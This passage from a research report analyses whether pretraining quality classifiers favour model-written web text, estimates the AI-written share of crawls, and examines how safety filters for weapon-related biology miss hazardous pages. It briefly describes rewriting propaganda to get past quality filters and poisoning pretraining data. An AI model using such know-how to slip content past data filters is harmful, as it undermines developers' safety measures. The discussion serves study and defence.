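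Tripto and colleagues also used a more general Nvidia classifier that labels documents as low, medium or high quality. When the models had no theme to follow, their documents clustered in the medium category, while the human ones were spread more widely. A filter that removes only low-quality documents would tend to favour the model-written ones, while a filter that keeps only high-quality documents would tend to favour the human ones. The same classifier could therefore favour either group, depending on the threshold.

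Other filters in a pipeline can also remove more model-written text than human text. Before scoring, Tripto and colleagues removed documents that were hard to read, unusually tokenised, very high or very low in perplexity, or nearly identical in meaning to another document. Human documents and those that many models had written on assigned themes survived these steps at the highest rates. Documents from a single model survived less often, which Tripto and colleagues attribute to their lack of variety. Similar web articles from one popular chatbot might therefore be removed more often than human articles, but only if the developer compares documents by meaning, and most of the pipelines described earlier compare wording.

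Perplexity filters usually remove text at both extremes of predictability, unlike the preference for predictable text discussed earlier. *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, in which a small reference model measures each document's perplexity and the developer discards the documents furthest from the median. Very predictable prose can therefore be removed along with gibberish. Seo and colleagues propose a substitute that takes much less compute because it needs only word frequencies. It calculates the average and spread of how common a document's tokens are, and discards documents where either is unusual, such as pages of blank lines and lists of nouns without sentences. Fluent model-written articles have an ordinary mix of common and rare words, so they would probably pass this filter even when a perplexity filter would remove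 them. Seo and colleagues didn't compare human and model-written text, though.

Developers' choices of threshold also hint that model authorship doesn't guarantee a high score. *IMU-1* (2026) describes a small language model whose training data combined web pages with Cosmopedia v2, a collection of model-written textbooks, both filtered with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Web pages needed more than 2.75 in the first training stage and more than 3.2 in the second, whereas the textbooks needed only 2.0 and then 2.3. The lower thresholds would have been unnecessary if the textbooks reliably scored above 3. The developers may have wanted more synthetic text, but the classifier evidently rated a good part of it below the level they required of web pages. This could be because the rubric favours school-level material, while Cosmopedia also covers advanced subjects.

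The web pages in that mixture came from DCLM-Edu, which consists of DCLM pages that also passed FineWeb-Edu's classifier. The two filters have different weaknesses, but if both favoured the same style, the second would add to the effect of the first, and testing each alone could understate the combined preference.

Some developers already use rewriting to raise quality. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes ELMOD, a German-first language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Its developers closely followed Hugging Face's recipe, with the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small as the annotator. They selected pages that scored about 1.5 to 2, close to high educational quality, and had them rephrased.

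The ELMOD team rewrites borderline pages to make better use of them. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz present nearly the same operation as a vulnerability, warning that a malicious actor could rewrite propaganda to get it past a quality filter. Rephrasing can make text more useful for training, as Su and colleagues also assumed when they rephrased top pages for Nemotron-CC. But a higher classifier score after rephrasing is poor evidence that the text has become more useful, because a rephrased tea review can also score higher. The better test is whether a model trained on the rephrased pages outperforms one trained on the originals.

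### When people write like a chatbot

The opposite case is human text in a format that language models often use. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, a paper describing a family of French and English models, tested whether quality filters favour benchmark questions that have leaked onto the web. They formatted 35 benchmark items as separate documents, each with a question, any answer choices and a worked solution. Fifteen came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and ten from GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They mixed these with 99,965 FineWeb pages and recorded where each of four classifiers ranked them among the 100,000 documents.

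DCLM's classifier ranked every planted MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5%. If a developer kept only that 5%, the share of such items in the corpus would grow about twentyfold, the maximum possible at that cutoff. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the items high, though less consistently. The classifier that Godey and colleagues built for their own models gave the items no strong advantage. The fourth was an older fastText classifier that the Allen Institute for AI used for the first OLMo models.

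People wrote the questions in these benchmarks, so DCLM's classifier can't have been responding to model authorship. Godey and colleagues suggest that it favours a short question followed by a direct answer and brief reasoning, because the examples of good text it was trained on, OpenHermes and ELI5, have that form. Chatbots answer in the same form, so a website of chatbot answers to common questions would probably rank high too, as would a human expert's question-and-answer page.

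Godey and colleagues designed the planted test to explain a difference they had found between real corpora. They searched the training data of two generations of OLMo models for exact copies of MMLU questions and found 1% of the questions in the first generation's data and 24% in the second's. The first generation used the older classifier, and the second used DCLM's. This suggests that the change of classifier may have contributed to the increase, but the training mixes differ in other ways, and some matches are generic phrases like "Which of the following statements is true?", which aren't evidence of leakage. The planted test used only 35 items, so it could reveal a very strong preference but not measure a moderate one.

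The Gaperon classifier's annotator was also a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Godey and colleagues had this model, Llama 3.1, label 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality based on accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness, rather than teaching value. The two classifiers treat benchmark items differently, which suggests that changing the annotation prompt can change what a classifier prefers even when the annotator family stays the same. But Godey and colleagues also trained a whole encoder on the labels, whereas Hugging Face kept Arctic-Embed frozen, so the prompt may not explain all of the difference.

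A classifier that doesn't favour exam questions could still favour model-written articles. Four of the six criteria in Gaperon's prompt (clarity, coherence, grammar and depth) reward qualities that model-written text usually has or appears to have. Godey and colleagues planted only benchmark items, so their test doesn't cover this. Planting matched pairs of human-written and model-written articles in the same haystack would be an easy extension. The articles' ranks would show which ones a filter would keep at a given pass rate, whatever scale the classifier uses.

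### Crossing a detector with a quality score

Rewriting experiments and planted documents show how classifiers score texts that researchers prepared. On the web, however, many model-written pages are shop listings, spam or filler for search engines, and people have heavily edited others. A detector run over a web crawl would capture this mixture.

The nearest precedent for using a detector this way is *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (2020), which describes running detectors for text by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, over half a billion English web pages. Pages that looked machine-generated tended to be incoherent, and human raters confirmed that the detectors were good at finding low-quality pages. The detectors did this better than classifiers trained to find spam. The same relationship probably doesn't hold today, because current models write much more fluently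 than GPT-2, whose output the detectors were trained on. If it did hold, quality classifiers would remove most model-written pages.

The 2020 results also show that a detector can easily measure something other than authorship. Few websites can have been publishing much GPT-2 output at the time, so most of the flagged pages were probably spam, bad translations or garbled text that shared some features with it. A modern detector could instead mistake polished human prose for model-written text.

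Researchers have now run better detectors at scale. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports scores for 5.1 million crawled pages from an open version of Pangram, a supervised detector. It sorts English pages into human, AI-edited and AI-generated text. The AI-edited category is useful here because it includes pages like Qwen's rewrites, where a model reworded content that a person supplied. In a test on texts that people and models had written together, Pangram flagged 94.2%, while Binoculars, which relies on perplexity, flagged 34.1%. The researchers used Binoculars as a second detector for English pages because it shares no training data with Pangram.

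Scoring the same pages for educational quality would be easier than interpreting the result. At the speed Hugging Face reported for its classifier, 5.1 million pages of a thousand tokens each would take about two hours on one H100.

The main problem is that a detector's errors may depend on the quality score. Perplexity-based detectors are most likely to mistake human prose for model output when it is formal and predictable, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier tends to give higher scores to such prose. Suppose that 10% of pages are model-written in both the high-scoring and low-scoring groups, and that the detector catches 90% of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of human pages in the low-scoring group and 5% in the high-scoring group, it will flag 9.9% of all low-scoring pages and 13.5% of all high-scoring pages. Model-written text would seem to be about a third more common among high-scoring pages,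 although the true shares are identical.

Researchers could use old crawls to correct for the detector's false alarms. Almost no page from before 2020 is model-written, so they could score a few hundred thousand of these pages, group them by educational score, measure the false alarm rate in each band, and use those rates to correct the counts for recent pages. This assumes that human writing in each band hasn't changed much, which is doubtful now that people who read a lot of chatbot prose may have started to write like it.

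A fair comparison would also need to match pages by subject and type of site, because a model-written shop listing and a human-written lecture differ in much more than authorship. An unmatched comparison instead measures whether the filter keeps a larger share of all model-written pages than of all human-written ones.

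## Does the filtered corpus hold a larger share of model-written text than the crawl?

The share of model-written pages in the filtered corpus depends on how common they are in the crawl, which subjects they cover and how strict the filter is, as well as on whether quality classifiers favour them. Several research groups have recently estimated how common they are. Nobody seems to have measured their share of one crawl before and after an educational filter, so the comparison has to rely on arithmetic and indirect evidence.

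### How much of the crawl is model-written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* gives the largest estimate of this kind, using the Pangram and Binoculars detectors on crawled pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, leaving out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. They sampled well-connected sites more heavily, then weighted the results to match the whole crawl. They estimate that about 24% of the pages in the August 2026 snapshot contained text that a language model had generated or edited.

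For Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (August 2026), Samuel Bestvater ran the same Pangram detector on random samples of English pages from Common Crawl. The detector found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 pages from July 2026, and on over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole websites instead of pages, counting a site as model-written if a language model wrote most or all of its informational prose. It found that 20.9% of the sites archived between January and July 2026 were model-written. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled pages as they first appeared in the Internet Archive, and estimated that about 35% were generated or assisted by a model by mid-2025. The highest figure comes from Graphite, a search-marketing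 firm. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, Graphite found that model-written articles briefly outnumbered human ones in November 2024 and that the two had been roughly equal since.

| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language | August 2026 | 24% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
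| Pew Research Center | English pages published since ChatGPT | July 2026 | Over a third |
| He and Govindan | English sites with enough prose | January to July 2026 | 20.9% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles and lists | Late 2024 to May 2025 | About half |

Much of the spread comes from the age of the pages. A Common Crawl snapshot mixes pages from last week with pages that have been online for fifteen years, and the older pages lower the average. Dolezal and colleagues retrieved the oldest archived copy of each page, so they measured what people were adding to the web, and Graphite also looked only at recent articles. For a pretraining corpus, the share across the whole snapshot is the better starting point because developers filter old and new pages together.

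The estimates also depend on what each study counts. Dolezal and colleagues judged each page by its longest paragraph, so a whole page would count as model-written even if a model wrote only that paragraph. Each site in He and Govindan's sample needed 15 pages of at least 200 tokens, after they discarded pages that mostly repeated others on the site. Only 117,069 of the 1.3 million sites they drew had that many. This probably removed many small business and personal sites, where Visokay and colleagues found the most model-written text. Graphite's count leaves out pages that aren't articles or lists, such as shop pages and forums.

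The model-written share also differs by language. Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for pages entirely in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. The gap hardly changed when they adjusted for page length, domain type and how well connected the sites were. But their detector was much weaker on other languages, and they had to estimate how much weaker it was from test texts that covered only some of those languages.

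Researchers don't agree on how much help from a model makes a text model-written. *EditLens* (2025), which describes the family of detectors that both Pew and Visokay and colleagues used, cites an OpenAI study in which about two thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT asked for changes to the user's own text. A product page that a shopkeeper wrote and a chatbot tidied up may therefore count as model-written in one study and not in another. In a study that tried to exclude such cases, He and Govindan had models polish the pages of 328 human-written sites, and their classifier wrongly labelled at most three of those sites as model-written.

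### What detector errors do to the estimates

A detector flags some human pages and misses some model-written ones. Let *q* be the true share of model-written pages, *s* the fraction of them that the detector catches, and *e* the fraction of human pages that it flags by mistake. The share of all pages it flags is then

$$f = q\,s + (1-q)\,e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{f-e}{s-e}$$

Suppose a detector flags 10% of pages and catches 72% of the model-written ones. If it wrongly flags 1% of human pages, the true share of model-written pages is about 13%. If it wrongly flags 4.5%, the true share is about 8%.

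Those values of *s* and *e* are realistic for Pangram's open detector. Visokay and colleagues ran it on 30 snapshots from before 2022, when almost every flag must have been a mistake. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. To check that these were mistakes, they ran a stronger commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which the open detector had flagged. The open detector caught 72% of a standard collection of model-generated English text and 36% of model-generated texts in eight other languages. Visokay and colleagues built these errors into a statistical model that lets the false-alarm rate vary with a page's language, length, domain type and links.

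Their interval for August 2026, 22.9% to 24.4%, is still probably too narrow. They could measure false alarms on real web pages but had to take the catch rate from test collections. They acknowledge that a change in the catch rate after 2022 would look the same in their data as a change in the amount of model-written text, so they can only tell the two apart by assumption. The second detector, Binoculars, caught 73% of the same model-generated test texts, but in the fitted model it could hardly tell model-written web pages from human ones, so the result depends mostly on Pangram.

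He and Govindan used only Binoculars and compensated for its weakness by combining its scores for 15 pages per site. On test sites whose authorship they knew, they labelled 0.12% of human sites as model-written and missed about 2% of model-written ones. They describe their figures as lower bounds because Binoculars fails to recognise text from the newest models. Their test sites contained text that models had written from scratch, which is easier to detect than the edited text on many real pages.

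The results from Pew and from Visokay and colleagues are harder to reconcile. Both studies used the same detector on the same archive a month apart, yet Pew's figure for English pages is 10% and Visokay and colleagues' is 33%. Pew didn't correct for detector errors, but the correction would only raise its figure to about 13%, because the detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in Pew's samples from before ChatGPT. This low rate of false alarms suggests that Pew set a stricter threshold for flagging a page, which would also make the detector miss more. Both studies can be right only if the detector, as Pew used it, caught about 28% of the pages that Visokay and colleagues count. That is possible if many of those pages contain only light editing.

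Visokay and colleagues' figure of 33% looks high when checked against Pew's data. If the detector flags 10% of all pages in Pew's sample, about 35% of those published since ChatGPT's release and 1% of older ones, then the newer pages make up about 26% of the sample. The 33% would be more than the share of all newer pages, including those written by people. The comparison is rough, since owners can revise old pages with a chatbot and many web pages carry no reliable date. A range from 13% to 33% for English pages in mid-2026 seems a fairer summary than either study's figure.

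Verdicts on single pages are less reliable than these totals. Pew Research Center compared the open detector with a commercial one, Pangram 3.3, and found that they agreed on 96% of pages. But most pages are clearly human-written, so high agreement is easy to reach. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.61. If the two detectors flagged pages about equally often, these numbers imply that both flagged only about half of the pages that either one flagged.

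The upward trend also appears in punctuation counts, which don't rely on detectors. In Pew's samples, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in January 2023 to 11.2 in January 2026, and commas before the last item of a list rose from 34 to 56. People may have picked up some of these habits from chatbots, so the counts can't be converted into a share of model-written pages.

### From pass rates to enrichment

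Enrichment is the share of model-written pages after filtering divided by their share before it. If a share *q* of the crawl is model-written, and the filter keeps a fraction *p*<sub>1</sub> of the model-written pages and *p*<sub>0</sub> of the human ones, the share after filtering is

$$q' = \frac{q\,p_1}{q\,p_1 + (1-q)\,p_0}$$

Enrichment, *q*′/*q*, is the pass rate of model-written pages divided by the filter's overall pass rate. It exceeds 1 whenever model-written pages pass at a higher rate than other pages (*p*<sub>1</sub> > *p*<sub>0</sub>).

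If *q* is 24% and the filter keeps 10% of human pages and 13% of model-written pages, the model-written share rises to 29% in the filtered corpus, an enrichment of 1.21. If the filter keeps 7% of model-written pages instead, their share falls to 18%, an enrichment of 0.75. All three pass rates are invented, and no published measurement shows which case is closer to the truth.

The less a filter removes, the less it can raise the share of any kind of text, as with GneissWeb's looser filter. Hugging Face also released a version of FineWeb-Edu with the threshold lowered to 2. According to Emami Gohari and colleagues, this version keeps 5.4 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, so no kind of text could grow to more than 2.8 times its original share. Text that makes up 24% of the crawl can't grow to more than about four times its share under any filter, because it would then fill the whole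 corpus.

The rewriting experiment by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz gives one possible value for *p*<sub>1</sub>. Up to 14% of the rewritten pages passed the filter, compared with 8% of the originals. If model-written pages on the web had the same advantage, a crawl that was 24% model-written would produce a corpus that was up to 36% model-written. But the rewritten pages covered the same subjects as the originals. On the web, people use language models much more for some kinds of page than for others, and pass rates also differ widely between those kinds.

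### Where model-written pages are found

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5% of .com pages contained text generated or edited by language models in August 2026, compared with 14.6% of .org pages and about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. Adjusting for language, page length and links narrowed the gaps only slightly. Pew's shares for early 2026 are lower but follow the same order, with 9.4% for .com and about 1% for .edu and .gov.

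He and Govindan also ranked sites by PageRank, a measure of how many well-linked sites link to them. In the top tier, a few hundred sites such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained model-written text. In the bottom tier, which includes local businesses, clubs and personal sites, 27.5% did. The two lowest tiers hold about 70% of pages and account for about 79% of the growth since the end of 2021. They add that predominantly model-written sites sell goods and services more often than other sites, and belong to individuals or organisations less often.

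An educational filter should remove most of this commercial text. FineWeb-Edu's rubric favours school subjects, and *SmolLM2* (2025), a paper on a family of small Hugging Face models, contrasts FineWeb-Edu's educational material with DCLM's more diverse and conversational text. Filters can also select by source without seeing a page's address. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and on pages linked from Reddit favoured text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

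A preference for university and government sites wouldn't lower the flagged share much by itself, because those sites supply so few pages. In Pew's samples from early 2026, .edu and .gov supplied about one in 22 of the pages from the four main domain types. If a filter kept .edu and .gov pages at five times the rate of .com and .org pages, the flagged share across all four would fall only from 8.4% to 7.2%. A filter would have to separate pages by subject within .com, as FineWeb-Edu's does, to lower the share much further.

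A filter that rejects shop listings and keeps articles, however, would shift the corpus towards a kind of page that models now often write. Graphite counted about half of new English articles and lists as model-written, a far larger share than anyone has found among all pages. He and Govindan searched Bing for 10,000 how-to questions, and for about two thirds of them the first 20 results included at least one predominantly model-written site. FineWeb-Edu's rubric gives higher scores to text that is more academic than how-to guides, but many guides would score better than an advert.

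### A preference within each subject, a smaller share overall

A filter can favour model-written pages on every subject and still lower their overall share. The example crawl below covers two subjects and has 10,000 pages, of which 2,400 are model-written. The numbers are invented, but the overall pass rate of 8.5% is close to FineWeb-Edu's.

| Subject | Author | Pages in crawl | Pass rate | Pages kept |
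|---|---|---|---|---|
| School subjects | Human | 2,000 | 30% | 600 |
| School subjects | Model | 200 | 36% | 72 |
| Shopping and business | Human | 5,600 | 2% | 112 |
| Shopping and business | Model | 2,200 | 3% | 66 |
| All | Human | 7,600 | 9.4% | 712 |
| All | Model | 2,400 | 5.8% | 138 |

Model-written pages make up 24% of the crawl but 16% of the filtered corpus. The filter favours them within each subject, raising their share of the school pages from 9% to 11% and of the shopping pages from 28% to 37%. Their overall share falls because most of them are about shopping, and the filter rejects nearly all shopping pages. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

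Although the share of model-written text falls, the filter's preference for it still matters. A neutral filter that kept 30% of all school pages and 2% of all shopping pages would have kept 104 model-written pages, or 13% of its corpus. The preference raises that share by about a quarter. Anyone who compared only the corpus with the crawl would see an enrichment of 0.68 and might conclude that the filter works against model-written text. But the filter's choice of subjects cuts the share to 0.53 of its original size, and its preference for model-written pages then multiplies what is left by 1.27.

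The filter's design can reverse the result, for example when developers set a separate quality threshold for each topic, as *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes for Olmo 3. If the filter in the example kept the same fraction of pages in each subject, and model-written pages had the same relative advantage as before, the shopping pages would no longer disappear. Model-written text would then make up 31% of the corpus, more than in the crawl. Emphasizing subjects like science, as Ettinger and colleagues did, would lower the share again. Changes to the subject mix can therefore hide or exaggerate the effect of an unchanged preference.

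### Steps before the quality classifier

Language filtering can raise the share of model-written text before any quality classifier scores a page. FineWeb and Olmo 3 both keep only English text, and Visokay and colleagues estimate a higher share for English than for other languages. Their estimates give 33% for English-only pages and about 28% for English-only and mixed-language pages combined, against 24% for the whole crawl. On the August 2026 snapshot, the English filter would therefore raise the share by a factor of roughly 1.2 to 1.4, without any preference for a model's style.

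Rules that drop short pages also raise the share of model-written text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30% of pages with 300 words or more contain text generated or edited by a language model, against 15% of pages with fewer than 150 words. Dropping all the short pages would raise the overall share from 24% to 26%. Part of the difference between long and short pages may be measurement error, because detectors are less reliable on short texts but the estimates assume they catch model-written text equally well at every length.

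He and Govindan's data also suggest that recent pages pass rules of this kind a little more easily. They applied the rule-based quality filter from Dolma, an earlier Allen Institute corpus. The filter rejects repetitive text and pages with too few ordinary words. Among English pages of at least 200 tokens, it kept 79% of a sample from 2014 and 85% of a sample from 2020 to 2026. The spread of fluent model-written pages would explain such a rise, but websites have changed in many other ways since 2014.

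### Measuring the change directly

Hugging Face publishes both FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, so a researcher could run a detector over the two versions of one snapshot and compare their shares of model-written text. Barbaro and colleagues ran a detector from the company UncovAI over FineWeb, then trained models on the data with the flagged text, without it, and with some of the human text removed instead. The model trained on less text, all of it judged human, performed best. Their experiment tested how model-written text affects training, not how much of it passes an educational filter.

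The detector's false alarms could bias the result, in a direction that depends on the detector. On pages from before 2022, Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram's open detector wrongly flagged 5.2% of .com pages but only 2.2% of .edu pages, while Binoculars wrongly flagged 3.0% of .com pages and 4.9% of .edu pages. Without correction, Pangram would therefore tend to understate enrichment in an educational corpus, and Binoculars would tend to overstate it. If both detectors still showed enrichment after separate corrections for the filtered and unfiltered text, the finding would be fairly safe.

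Researchers can measure how much generated text passes a filter without using a detector if they track pages already known to be generated. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports such a test for Nepenthes, a tool that website owners use to trap AI crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. A reproduction of FineWeb's pipeline kept 3.0% of the archived maze pages. The source crawls for two FineWeb snapshots held 36 of these pages, and the researchers found one in the snapshots themselves, about as many as the pass rate predicts.

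Maze pages are decoys and read nothing like chatbot prose, so the 3.0% figure is weak evidence about model-written explanations. The same method would work on sites that openly publish chatbot articles, with human-written sites on the same subjects for comparison. Sites that disclose their use of a model may differ from those that conceal it, but the result would be the first real measurement of *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>0</sub>.

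### The date of the crawl

Enrichment matters more as model-written text becomes more common. The shares for two earlier dates are estimates, calculated backwards from the August 2026 figures and growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report. The last two rows use the invented pass rates from above, with 10% for human pages.

| | February 2023 | January 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages | 2% | 11% | 24% |
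| English only | 3% | 16% | 33% |
| No English | 2% | 9% | 17% |
| Corpus built from all pages, if the filter keeps 13% of model-written pages | 3% | 14% | 29% |
| Corpus built from all pages, if the filter keeps 7% of model-written pages | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The same preference raises the share of model-written text by less than one percentage point in a corpus from early 2023 and by five points in one from August 2026. The figures in the first column may be too high, because detector errors matter most when model-written text is rare.

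Existing corpora draw mostly on older snapshots. DCLM's pool is too old to contain much model-written text, though *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* predicts that the share in Common Crawl will grow. The version of FineWeb-Edu described in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) ends in October 2024. If its snapshots were evenly spaced from 2013 and equal in size, about 15% of its source pages would date from after early 2023. By the estimates above, model-written text would then make up around 1% of the source pages. Even if filtering doubled that share, model-written text would make up only about 2% of the corpus.

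The model-written share rises quickly with newer snapshots. FineWeb has since added snapshots up to June 2025, and *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model whose developers took FineWeb-Edu text only from snapshots between 2021 and 2025. On the same assumptions, if those snapshots end in mid-2025, about 4% of the source pages would be model-written, or 6% using the English-only estimates. For a developer who used only the August 2026 snapshot, the share would be 24% or more.

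Deduplication across snapshots should raise these shares, although nobody seems to have measured by how much. An old page can appear in dozens of snapshots, while most model-written pages are too recent to appear in more than a few. If a crawler captured 100 human-written pages ten times each and 20 model-written pages twice each, model-written text would make up about 4% of the captures but 17% of the distinct pages. Ettinger and colleagues deduplicated across all snapshots for Olmo 3, while FineWeb deduplicates each snapshot separately. The Olmo 3 corpus may therefore hold a larger share of model-written text than FineWeb's method would leave in the same snapshots.

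The model-written share of the crawl will probably keep rising even if people's use of language models stops growing. Graphite found that the model-written share of new articles levelled off after late 2024, while Visokay and colleagues found that the share of the whole crawl grew faster after January 2025 than before, by about eight percentage points a year. Both can be true because the crawl still contains many old human-written pages, so its model-written share takes years to catch up with the share among new pages.

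## Would hazardous explanations that pass the hazard filter be favoured too?

Nobody seems to have counted the hazardous pages that a hazard filter misses in a real corpus, or compared a quality classifier's scores for the human-written and model-written ones. Any estimate therefore has to start from the filter's miss rate, and *Deep Ignorance* gives the most detailed public account of such a filter.

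### How a hazard filter works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. To avoid handling dangerous material, they worked with proxy knowledge, which is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. They had labelled examples in the 24,453 research papers containing such knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology released with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of proxy knowledge.

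The first stage of O'Brien and colleagues' filter is a list of 6,178 technical terms that Llama 3.3 70B extracted from the proxy papers. A page with two or more of these terms goes on to the second stage, a classifier built on ModernBERT, a small language model suited to labelling text. The classifier scores the page in chunks and rejects it if any chunk scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a low score can get a page rejected. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the compute needed to train a model.

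They then pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final 50 billion tokens with more science and more instructions with answers. In the simplest version, they rejected every document that the term list flagged, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final one. Adding the classifier in the final phase reduced the share removed in that phase to 4.96%.

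| Filter in the main phase | Filter in the final phase | Multiple-choice test | Completion test | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term list | Term list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Term list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

The first two columns of scores come from WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives 25%. For the multiple-choice test, O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. For the completion test, they didn't show the model the choices and checked which of the four answers it gave the highest probability. The filtered models scored about the same as guessing on the completion test but kept some of their lead over chance on the multiple-choice test. That lead could come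 from knowledge that got past the filter or from remaining shortcuts for guessing the answer. The average score on four benchmarks of general ability hardly changed.

O'Brien and colleagues took the web pages in this experiment from a deduplicated version of DCLM, so the pages had already passed a quality classifier. Together, the quality filter and the hazard filter left the models with little proxy knowledge. But DCLM contains hardly any model-written pages, so the scores don't measure the effect of a preference for them.

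### How much the filter misses

The published accuracy figures cover only the term list. On a test set of research papers and model-written rewrites of papers, the list caught 98.0% of the documents with proxy knowledge (its recall) and so missed 2%. Of the documents it flagged, 58% had such knowledge (its precision). When O'Brien and colleagues added web pages to the test set, recall was 98.2% and precision fell to 44%.

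That miss rate may not hold for the web. O'Brien and colleagues drew the web pages they added to the second test from pages that the list had already flagged, so the list could not miss any of them. Consistent with this, the list missed about 194 proxy documents in each test, and therefore practically none of the 1,027 proxy web pages in the second. It also flagged practically all of the 6,637 harmless web pages. Nobody labelled a sample of the pages that the list had let through, which is where the misses would be. O'Brien and colleagues say they did not measure the filters' accuracy on the real corpus because labelling enough documents would have been too difficult. They infer high recall from the models' low scores on the proxy tests.

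False alarms are easier to estimate. Llama 3.3 labelled only 11% of about 75,000 flagged web pages as containing proxy knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues read some of the rejected pages and found that articles about the economic and social effects of COVID-19 were a common false alarm.

### Filtering tokens instead of pages

If a long page on public health contains one dangerous paragraph, a filter that works on whole pages must either drop the page or keep the paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while leaving biology intact.

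They got labelled examples with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. They marked tokens that strongly activated at least two medical features, extended the marks to neighbouring tokens with weaker activation, and trained a small classifier on the result. This classifier then labelled the whole pretraining corpus. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the new model's input, but it was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced each medical token.

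Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a loss of compute. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with placeholders for filtered tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. When whole documents were dropped instead, the figure was about a thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than dropping documents did.

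They also flipped some of the classifier's labels at random to test how much labelling mistakes matter. A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and each further increase had a smaller effect. Because the flips went in both directions, the experiment does not isolate the effect of missed tokens. When the models were large enough, lowering the classifier's threshold so that it removed more text of every kind made up for poor accuracy.

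With token filtering, a page could earn a high educational score and stay in the corpus with its dangerous paragraph blanked out. The quality classifier's preference could therefore matter only for hazardous tokens that the hazard classifier missed.

### What developers say about their own filters

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic built an experimental weapons-text filter, but they do not say that it was used for any released Claude model. They compared six ways of detecting such text and chose a small language model that they had fine-tuned on labelled examples. Filtering the pretraining data cut accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, that removed a third of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. General abilities did not drop significantly. They describe the models only as medium-sized and do not give the share of the data that the filter removed.

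Other developers have published less. Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers use basic data filtering for safety, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. EleutherAI's blog post on *Deep Ignorance* cites OpenAI's model card for its open-weight model, gpt-oss, as an example of a developer reporting such filtering. According to the post, as of August 2025 none of these developers had described their methods, how much data they removed or the measured effect on the model. Without those details, outsiders cannot estimate the miss rate for any leading commercial model.

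### Two filters in a row

The simplest calculation treats the two filters as independent, so that missing a page in one has no bearing on its score in the other. As before, it multiplies the number of hazardous pages by the miss rate *m* and the quality pass rate, but now separately for the *H*<sub>1</sub> model-written pages and the *H*<sub>0</sub> human-written ones, whose pass rates are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>0</sub>:

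$$N = m\,(H_1\,p_1 + H_0\,p_0)$$

The table applies this to a crawl with 1,000 hazardous pages of each kind. All the numbers are invented.

| | Model-written | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous pages in the crawl | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Left after a hazard filter with a 5% miss rate | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Kept if the quality filter passes 10% of both | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Kept if it passes 13% of model-written pages | 6.5 | 5 | 11.5 |
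| The same, with the miss rate cut to 2.5% | 3.25 | 2.5 | 5.75 |

The preference adds 1.5 pages on average, and halving the hazard filter's miss rate removes 5.75. Lowering the miss rate only to 4.35% would cancel the preference, bringing the total back to 10. If half of the hazardous pages were model-written, the quality filter would have to pass 30% of the model-written ones, three times its rate for human ones, for the preference to matter as much as halving the miss rate.

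The model-written share of hazardous pages could grow as model-written text spreads. If 1,800 of the 2,000 hazardous pages were model-written, the preference would add 2.7 pages instead of 1.5. At these pass rates, the preference can add at most 30%, even if language models wrote every hazardous page in the crawl.

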